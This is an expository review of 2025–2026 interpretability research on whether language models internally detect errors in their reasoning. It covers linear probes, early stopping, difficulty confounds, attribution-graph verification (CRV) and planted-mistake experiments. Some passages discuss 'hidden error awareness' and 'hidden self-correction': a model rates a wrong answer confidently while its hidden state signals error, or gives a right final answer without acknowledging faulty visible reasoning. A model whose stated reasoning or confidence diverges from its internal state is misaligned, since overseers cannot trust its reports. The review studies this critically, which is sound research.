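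Calibration did not carry over well to new kinds of problem. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. On AIME it still scored 0.76, but its predictions were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME.

The team also trained a probe to predict, at the end of every paragraph, whether the next answer would be right. For the 8B model on MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at its peak near the end. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH are right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak if every answer counted equally. In later chunks, the chain also contains earlier answers, which may make it easier to predict whether the next one is right.

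#### Stopping early

Researchers can use a calibrated probe to decide when to stop a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues cut off each of the 8B model's solutions to about 500 MATH problems at the first answer whose predicted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | none |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

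The loss at the lower threshold is about two problems. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe gave 87.4% for a similar number of tokens.

Stopping at a fixed number is a weak baseline because it can't adapt to the problem. Stopping once two successive answers agreed might also save many tokens, but the team did not try this. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that the models keep writing after the probe has become confident, but they may still be using the information, since they might write for even longer without it.

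### A probe for whole solutions

Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and suggested that training on long chains of thought strengthens it. But the chat model supplied only one training example per problem, while its reasoning counterpart supplied about six. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found strong signals in several ordinary models. They used a linear probe:

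p(error) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the finished solution, rescaled so that each of its numbers has the same spread. The probe's weights are w, its constant is b, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

Each of nine models solved 100 problems from MATH. The researchers chose a layer for the probe by five-fold cross-validation, each time training the probe on four fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest. They also tested the probes for five of the models on 200 new problems.

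| Model | Solutions correct | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

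The 0.95 in the paper's abstract is the 3B model's score on new problems, which the paper gives as 0.956 in one table and 0.953 in another. No other model scored close to that on new problems. The cross-validation scores are inflated because the researchers picked the layer that maximised them. The 1.5B model, for example, scored 0.918 in cross-validation but 0.724 on new problems. The 72B model had the highest cross-validation score, 0.977, but the paper reports no test of it on new problems.

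The largest model also solved fewer problems than the 3B model, which is odd. A likely reason is the 512-token limit on solutions. A solution cut off at the limit has no final answer and counts as wrong. Its last hidden state comes from the middle of a calculation, and should be easy to distinguish from one just after a final answer. The paper doesn't report how many solutions hit the limit. If many did, that would help explain why ten training problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.917 on the 3B model.

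A token limit can badly distort correctness labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct.

### Is the signal hidden from the reader?

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, so a low rating is a weak sign of error. For the 3B model, the rating detected errors with an AUROC of 0.674. Generating five solutions and checking whether they agree scored 0.823, which is also below the probe. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model gave a rating of at least 4 while the probe estimated a more than 50% chance of error.

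The researchers call this hidden error awareness. They think the models detect their own errors internally but conceal them. To test whether the text also reveals the errors, they trained a classifier on only the wording of the first step. It scored 0.590, while a probe on the hidden state at the end of that step scored 0.787.

The 0.787 for the first step comes from a sample of 89 solutions, on which the hidden state at the end of the full solution scored only 0.800. The first step was therefore nearly as informative as the whole solution. The 0.953 comes from a different sample, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.787. The comparison with the text classifier may also mix samples, because the paper gives its sample size as 200.

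The text classifier is a weak baseline because it counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and cannot follow an argument. In one of the paper's examples, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much the farmer collects in a week. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day but multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe puts the chance of an error at 93%, while the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. But anyone who reads the solution can see the mistake. The hidden state can also carry information from the problem statement, which the classifier for the first step did not receive.

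Kirin compared a probe with a stronger text baseline. The probe read hidden states from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. It used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, and only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. But the text baseline, a second language model fine-tuned to predict the outcome from the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was in the visible text.

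### How much of it is difficulty?

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy, and has no information about the reasoning, would reach an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random right solution above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the right solution is from an easy problem and the wrong one from a hard problem, and the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 0.18, both are from the same kind of problem, and these ties add 0.09.

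Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the point as a formula:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both solutions are attempts at the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gets exactly 0.5 within problems. If a test has one solution per problem, as in the main experiment by Yuan and colleagues, λ is 0 and the AUROC cannot show whether the probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

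To test how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and used the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, to predict whether each solution was right. This predictor used nothing from the solution itself, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the range that studies of hidden states report.

Bulut then rebuilt Joey David's 2025 probe, which reads the first four tokens of a solution. The data contained 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Across problems, the probe scored 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it scored 0.496, and it stayed at chance at later positions up to token 512. The score across problems also fell to about 0.55 by token 32 and stayed there. This suggests that the probe mostly picks up what remains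 of the problem statement in the hidden state, which fades as the model writes. A probe trained on differences within problems reached at most 0.556, and three problems accounted for most of the gain.

Bulut tested hidden states at the beginning of a solution, not at a completed intermediate answer, where Zhang and colleagues placed their probes. Bulut predicts that the same control would substantially lower those probes' scores.

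Yuan and colleagues did run a control within problems, on complete solutions. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems, kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions, and measured the gap between the average probe scores of wrong and right solutions in standard deviations. The gap was 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.69 for Llama, but only 0.13 for the 14B model. For the reasoning model it was −0.30, meaning right solutions looked slightly more like errors, although with 14 problems this may be chance. If the scores followed bell curves, a gap of 0.55 would give an AUROC of about 0.65. So the probe for the 3B model seems to detect something about the attempt itself, but far less than 0.95 suggests.

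Kirin found a somewhat stronger effect. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same logic question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The signal was strongest when the wrong answer was going to appear sooner than the right one, so the probe may partly detect how soon the model will answer. The test was inconclusive on grade-school maths and on a second version of the model.

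### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve reasoning with their probe in four ways.

They first steered the models away from the error direction while they wrote:

new h = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. With α = 1 this removes the component of h along ŵ, and with α = 8 it replaces the component with −7 times its original value. In the second attempt, the models wrote up to 12 solutions per problem and the probe picked the one with the lowest predicted chance of error. In the third, the models revised their solutions. For the fourth, the researchers took problems that a model sometimes got right and patched hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt, either completely or as a blend. The table gives the share of correct answers.

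| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: none | 53% | 60% |
| Steering: α = 1 | 55% | 61% |
| Steering: α = 8 | 47% | 64% |
| Best of 12: random pick | 56% | 72% |
| Best of 12: probe's pick | 62% | 70% |
| Best of 12: most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Best of 12: perfect pick | 88% | 91% |
| Revision: none | 60% | 70% |
| Revision: always | 57% | 67% |
| Revision: keep the version the probe prefers | 60% | 70% |
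| Revision: only if the answer is wrong | 61% | 71% |
| Patching: none | 65% | 33% |
| Patching: complete replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Patching: half-and-half blend | 0% | 7% |
| Subtracting the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |

None of the methods gave a large, reliable improvement. The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects how well the computation is going but cannot be used to redirect it.

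These experiments hardly test whether later parts of the model use the signal to guide what the model does. Picking the best of 12 solutions changes nothing inside the model and only tests whether the probe can rank attempts at the same problem. Poor results are what one would expect if the probe mostly detects the problem's difficulty. The revision experiment tests whether the models can repair a wrong solution when prompted. They mostly couldn't, even when the researchers requested revisions only for wrong answers.

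Patching and steering do change the model, but a hidden state copied from another solution also carries that solution's wording and its place in the argument, so it can disrupt the text for reasons unrelated to errors. An equal blend of two states may not resemble any state the model normally produces, as with the displaced states in the geometric example by Grant and colleagues. The blend did more damage than complete replacement, which also suggests this.

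Subtracting the error direction, the most specific of the interventions, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% (last row of the table). Stronger subtraction, with α = 2, also gave 47%. This gain goes against the paper's conclusion, and the paper does not discuss it. But all the 7B results in the patching experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, so the sample may have been only 15 problems. In that case the model solved just two more problems, which may be due to chance.

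If a model used an error signal to decide when to check its work, subtracting the signal should make it check less and get more answers wrong. So a lack of improvement after subtraction would not be evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

#### What a decisive test would need

The direction would have to separate right and wrong attempts at the same problem, because otherwise the researchers might be changing the model's representation of difficulty. They would need to shift the hidden state both ways along this direction, by amounts that occur naturally, and compare the effect with that of equally large shifts in random directions. The sample would have to be large enough to detect a change of a few percentage points.

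They would also have to measure how often the model re-checks its work, lowers its stated confidence or changes its answer, as well as its accuracy. If the model uses the signal, strengthening it during a correct solution should make these behaviors more common, and weakening it during a wrong solution should make them less common. If neither intervention changed these behaviors, and later layers did not restore the signal, the claim that the signal is only diagnostic would be much stronger.

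*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) meets some of these conditions. It compares three ways of finding a steering vector, including using the weights of a probe and optimising a vector directly, on 512 test problems that the model solves through a series of arithmetic steps. Steering turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, with no consistent gain. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were from right to wrong. The vectors clearly influence what the model writes, but they don't act as a control for correctness. Kirin also failed to improve generation by steering along directions taken from probes.

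### Can a probe find the step that went wrong?

A probe that detects mistakes should respond when the mistake happens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in their reasoning mode. Each model wrote about 144,000 solutions to 35,854 maths problems, most of them very hard.

The researchers divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong solution, they had the model continue from many of these steps, usually 8 times per step and sometimes 16. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that step.

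This share can drop to zero and recover, because a model may notice a mistake and correct it. The researchers therefore define the value of a step as the highest share at that step or any later one, and count a solution as lost at the first step whose value is 0.1 or less. Suppose the numbers of successes out of 8 at successive points are 6, 5, 0, 3, 0 and 0. The third point still has a value of 3/8, because the share rises to 3/8 at the fourth, so the solution is not lost until the fifth.

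This gives three kinds of wrong solution. In some, the model had almost no chance of solving the problem even before the first step. Others lost their chance of reaching the right answer partway through, and a few could still have reached it at the end.

The researchers then trained a small transformer as a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at one token in every step. A wrong answer counts as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

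| Wrong solutions | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Never lost | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked and where the final answer appeared, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as use of the hidden states, and the probe's advantage was smaller. When they removed the effects of length, rated difficulty, source and answer form from the probe's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. The probe therefore detects more than rated difficulty, though a rating doesn't capture how hard a problem is for a particular model.

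This probe missed most of the solutions that were lost from the start, which a pure difficulty detector should be best at catching, and did best on those that were never lost. After controls for length, difficulty and the initial chance of success, it still missed solutions lost partway more often than those never lost, by 12 percentage points for the 8B model and 4 for the 4B model. The probe may respond to answers that are not yet settled, which would make a confidently pursued mistake look much like a correct solution. But the pattern depends on how the probe is trained. When Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states to predict the success rates of the continuations, it gave solutions lost partway lower scores than those never lost, so the hidden states contain enough information for either ranking.

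The researchers trained another probe to locate the step at which a solution was lost, using about 9,000 solutions from the 4B model in which that step was known. The probe read the complete solution and selected one step. They compared it with a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because solutions are typically lost about 70% of the way through.

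The probe came within two steps of the right place in 46.3% of 2,289 new solutions, and the length rule in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup but had no clear advantage under another. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that predicts success rates, which scored 43% compared with 50% for the length rule. The first probe, the one for the final answer, gave lower scores at the step where an 8B solution was lost, by 3.5 percentage points compared with all other steps but only half a point compared with steps at a similar depth.

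These failures don't prove that the information is missing. The researchers made an error in storing the positions, so about half of the hidden states meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy, since 8 or 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. The researchers think this noise matters more than the storage error.

A solution can go wrong at a step that contains no error. A model can make a valid but unhelpful move and never reach the answer, or it can make a false statement and later correct it. A probe might miss the unhelpful move and still detect the false statement, so other researchers look for steps that are themselves wrong, either by examining the graph of the computation behind each step or by inserting mistakes at known places.

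## Telling correct from incorrect steps by the graph of the computation

A probe can flag a doubtful step, but it can't show what the model did wrong. Tracing the computation behind the step might, much as a programmer finds a bug by following a program line by line. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method based on this idea, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). It draws a graph of the computation at each reasoning step and uses measurements of the graph to predict whether the step is correct.

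### Sparse features and transcoders

The obvious units for such a graph are the neurons in the feed-forward layers, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons.

Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024, offer a way around this. A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward layer that has far more units, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units sparse features. Each feature reads the hidden state as a linear probe does, but stays at zero unless the result is large enough. An active feature adds its own fixed vector to the output, in proportion to its activation:

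feed-forward output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant,

where a₁ is the activation of the first feature and d₁ is its vector. Training brings this sum close to the original layer's output while keeping most activations at zero. It does not determine what any feature means. Researchers work that out afterwards by looking at texts that activate the feature. If most of them concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

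### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used sparse features to draw attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic. An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at one next token for one prompt. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another:

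edge = activation of the source × strength of the connection.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

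The graph contained both a two-step path and a shortcut. On the two-step path, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". As an example with invented numbers, a Texas feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to an "Austin" feature contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.8, the "Austin" feature receives 2.3 in total.

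Lindsey's team then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the state. However, the team suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never have in normal operation.

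### What the graph leaves out

A transcoder does not reproduce the original layer exactly, and its errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen's team replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts that the original model got right but was not very confident about. When drawing a graph, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as error nodes, so that the output for that prompt exactly matches the original model's. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.

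The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". This is a serious gap for studying reasoning, because the main function of the rule-locating heads in Gemma is to find the right rule to attend to, and an attribution graph would not explain how they find it.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph still explains about 80% of the behaviour, but it can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes.

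The length of a path can also be misleading. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Because this bias is towards hiding intermediate steps, it makes the Texas step more credible, but the shortcut in the Dallas graph might partly be an artefact.

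### From a graph to a prediction

Zhao and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose an ordinary chat model because the searching and backtracking of a reasoning model would make it harder to isolate a single step. Their method has four stages:

1. They train a separate transcoder for each of the 32 feed-forward layers and put it in place of that layer. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once. Its features write only to its own layer's output, so it is not the kind that can skip layers.
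2. For each step in a chain of thought, they build an attribution graph at the step's last token, tracing back from up to ten likely next tokens.
3. They prune the graph and summarise it in a fixed list of numbers.
4. They train a classifier on labelled steps to predict from these numbers whether a step is correct. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

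The numbers fall into three groups. The first describes the graph and the prediction as a whole, including how many features are active and how confident the model is in its next token. The second describes the nodes, including their average and maximum activation, their influence on the output, and their layers. The third describes the graph's shape, including its density and whether a few nodes act as hubs. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. A graph with 10 nodes has 90 possible directed edges, so if it has 18 edges, its density is 0.2.

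The graph starts from the last token of the step, so it traces the model's prediction of what comes next, after any mistake is already in the text. Features active at the moment of the mistake appear in the graph only if they also influence that later prediction.

#### Labelling the steps

The steps came from arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, GSM8K word problems, and Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether each step was correct.

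For the two artificial tasks, the researchers added an automatic check. After each step, they asked the 8B model to write the simplified expression, and a program tested whether the expression's value had changed. For example, if the model correctly reduces (3 + 5) × 2 to 8 × 2, the value is still 16. The researchers kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge alone.

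Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 artificial steps by hand, with wrong steps deliberately overrepresented. The human labels agreed with each other in 87.3% of cases and with the judge in 84.1%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.42 among the humans and 0.26 between the humans and the judge. Most disagreements were about steps after an earlier mistake, where a calculation can be valid but start from a wrong number. The team therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution.

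Few of the remaining steps were wrong: 0.2% of 126,624 Boolean steps, 1.2% of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of 8,737 GSM8K steps. The Boolean test set, a fifth of the data, would have contained only about 50 wrong steps.

### Better than the baselines, but the baselines are weak

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps. For each type of baseline, it shows the best result on each task.

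| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Changes in hidden states across layers | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

CRV is clearly ahead on all three tasks. The choice of classifier doesn't explain the lead, because a simple logistic regression on the same graph measurements scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738.

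The probe scores are surprisingly low, though. The probes that Yuan and colleagues trained on the same model scored 0.70 to 0.81. Those probes classified complete solutions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Zhao's probes could have been better. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, Zhao's team searched for the best layer and selected layer 0, where the hidden states are just the token embeddings. Their average over a step depends only on which tokens the step contains, and includes nothing the model computed from them. The search used a small validation set with so few wrong steps that it may have missed the best layer.

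The baselines that use output probabilities measure only how confident the model is about the next token. No baseline was a second language model trained to spot wrong steps from their wording. That missing comparison matters because such a model matched a hidden-state probe in Kirin's experiment on logic questions.

CRV would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones. About 12 in 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, so CRV would catch about 11 of those and wrongly flag about 366 correct steps. To catch the same share of wrong steps on GSM8K, it would flag 80% of the correct ones.

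#### A signal before the step begins

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. The AUROC was 0.687 on Boolean expressions, 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. Building the graphs after the step was finished raised the first two scores to 0.759 and 0.925 but did not improve the GSM8K score.

A graph from before the step may show a mistake being prepared, but it may also show only that a difficult step is coming. On arithmetic, CRV kept its lead when the researchers compared expressions with equal numbers of operators, so it detects more than the length of the expression. But steps within one solution still differ in how likely they are to be wrong. In GSM8K, the judge had to count introductory phrases and accurate restatements as correct, so a classifier could do better than chance just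 by distinguishing these from calculations. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem, as Bulut did for probes, would help here too, but the team did not do this.

When Zhao's team plotted the graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay within the wider spread of correct ones, leaving a region that contained only correct steps. The team calls this region a "zone of computational integrity", but the same explanation might apply here, with the region containing the steps that are too easy to get wrong.

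### Do errors look alike across tasks?

A classifier trained on one task mostly failed on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Of the six transfers, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best baseline, and two were worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks at once restored the arithmetic and GSM8K scores to about their previous levels, but the Boolean score stayed well below its previous level.

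Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks arise from distinct patterns of computation. That may be right, but the graphs of correct steps also differ between tasks, because a word problem activates different features from a bracketed expression. If more features are usually active in GSM8K than in arithmetic, a threshold learned on arithmetic will be wrong for GSM8K, even if errors shift the number in the same way. Under either explanation, a developer would need labelled errors for every new kind of problem.

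### Two corrected answers

To test whether the graphs contain causes of errors, Zhao's team changed individual features in two cases.

In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It calculated 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The classifier's most important measurements pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model redo the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

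In the second case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly reached 41, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The researchers suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1, so they amplified a multiplication feature. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and got −41.

Both results fit the proposed causes, but the team does not report how many other corrections it tried, or whether changing other features of similar strength would have worked as well. A last-layer feature also acts directly on the choice of the next token, so suppressing one that promotes "Multiply" makes the model more likely to write "Add", whatever led it to the wrong operation. We still don't know why the model was inclined to multiply too early.

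The multiplication feature isn't an error signal either, because the model needs to multiply at the next step. The feature was just active too early. Two examples show that changing a feature found through a graph can repair an answer, but not that the classifier's measurements generally reflect the causes of errors. Zhao and colleagues describe the interventions as a proof of concept.

### Does CRV explain errors?

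The classifier doesn't know what any feature means. It receives the maximum activation but not the fact that the most active feature represents multiplication, so it can't check whether multiplication is appropriate at that point. CRV resembles a probe in this respect, and Zhao's team acknowledges the limitation. In the first case, researchers who knew the rules of arithmetic found the explanation by examining the graph. They could have done the same for a step that a probe had flagged.

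The shape of the graph also contributes less than you would expect from the method's name. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of shape lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those of individual nodes lowered it to 0.883 and removing the overall statistics to 0.896. The groups overlap, so a small drop doesn't mean that a group has no information. Still, most of the performance doesn't depend on how the nodes are connected. The researchers had a reason for including each measurement. For example, a sparse, fragmented graph might indicate a breakdown in the flow of information. But a correlation with errors doesn't confirm these interpretations.

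Attribution graphs are more informative when someone examines what the individual features represent. In one example from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing (2026)*, the graph for the word "Wait" contained features that promote hesitation but none that checked the proposed answer. A classifier based on counts and averages doesn't interpret features this way, and doing so is hard to automate.

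#### What it costs

A linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model, whereas CRV needs a graph for every step. The researchers allowed up to 4,096 feature nodes per graph and processed them in batches of 16, which could mean about 256 batches of backward passes through the model for one step. They don't report the time per step, but describe the whole method as needing orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives.

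CRV also needs a large set of transcoders before it can produce any graphs. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the 32 transcoders have about 34 billion weights in total, over four times as many as the model they help to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor.

#### Later work

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Python, Java and C++ programs written by Gemma-2-2B, treating each line as a step. It reports that graph measurements again predicted correctness better than the baselines, and that changing selected nodes corrected some faulty code. This extends the method to another model and kind of task, but it is not an independent replication, because the CRV paper's first author is also a joint first author of *CodeCircuit*. The correctness labels came from another language model, GPT-4o,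 rather than from running the programs.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails (2026)* applied similar measurements to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers were deeper, denser and less dominated by a few nodes than those for wrong answers. The study suggests that deeper graphs indicate multi-step reasoning, although depth can also depend on the type of transcoder. These results make it more plausible that correct and incorrect computations differ in measurable ways, but they do not test CRV on reasoning steps. Nobody seems to have independently replicated or directly challenged the original CRV experiment, whose results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

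## Mistakes inserted into the reasoning: does the model notice?

Researchers have to find a model's own mistakes before they can study them, and both human and automatic labels for wrong steps have proved noisy. Inserting a mistake avoids this problem, because the researchers know where it is and what the step should have been. Zhang, Du and colleagues replaced written states with false ones in the shuffling task, and others have inserted wrong sums into the reasoning of general models.

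In one example problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she earns each day. If the mistake 3 + 4 = 6 is inserted at the start of its reasoning, the model can continue from there, find that 10 eggs are left, and answer $20. It can correct the sum openly, get 9 eggs, and answer $18. Or it can reach $20 in its reasoning but give $18 as its final answer, without mentioning the mistake.

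The last outcome was the most common one on grade-school problems for three of the four reasoning models that Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*.

### A right answer after wrong reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a final answer, which often contains a short worked solution. Phan's team asked GPT-5 to write the opening of a solution to each problem in GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. GPT-5 had to miscalculate at the earliest plausible step, stop there, and give no hint that anything was wrong. The team put this text at the start of each model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They then checked the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

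On GSM8K, the three R1-Distill models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) corrected the mistake in their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55 to 77% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result but their final answer was right. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its reasoning in 43% of cases, and in another 20%, only its final answer was right. On MATH500, it corrected the mistake in its reasoning in 82% of cases.

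Phan and colleagues call a recovery in the final answer "hidden self-correction" and take it as evidence that the model has detected the mistake internally. But in their example about the ducks, the final answer works through the problem again and states that 3 + 4 = 7, which a model can do without having detected the mistake.

The researchers tried to rule this out by changing the model's context when it wrote the final answer. The table shows how often a right answer followed wrong reasoning on GSM8K.

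| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistake only | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Question removed | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning ends right after the mistake | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

The models can recover without the question, so they aren't just ignoring the reasoning and starting again from the prompt. However, the planted text still states that the woman eats 3 eggs and uses 4, so a model can redo the sum from there. The last row suggests that a wrong conclusion can itself mislead a model. When Qwen3-4B was given only the faulty sum, without any argument built on it, it answered correctly about four times out of five.

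The R1 models still recovered in 69 to 72% of cases on new versions of the problems with different names and numbers, so memory of published answers doesn't explain the recoveries.

### The critique vector

To look for an internal sign of the mistake, Phan's team took 1,000 GSM8K training problems that a model answered correctly both with and without a planted mistake. For each problem, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer in each run. The critique vector at each layer is the average state with a planted mistake minus the average state without one.

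The team interpreted the vector with the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the network into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In the 32B model, they included "Wait", "however" and "but". These readings come from later layers than the ones the team steered.

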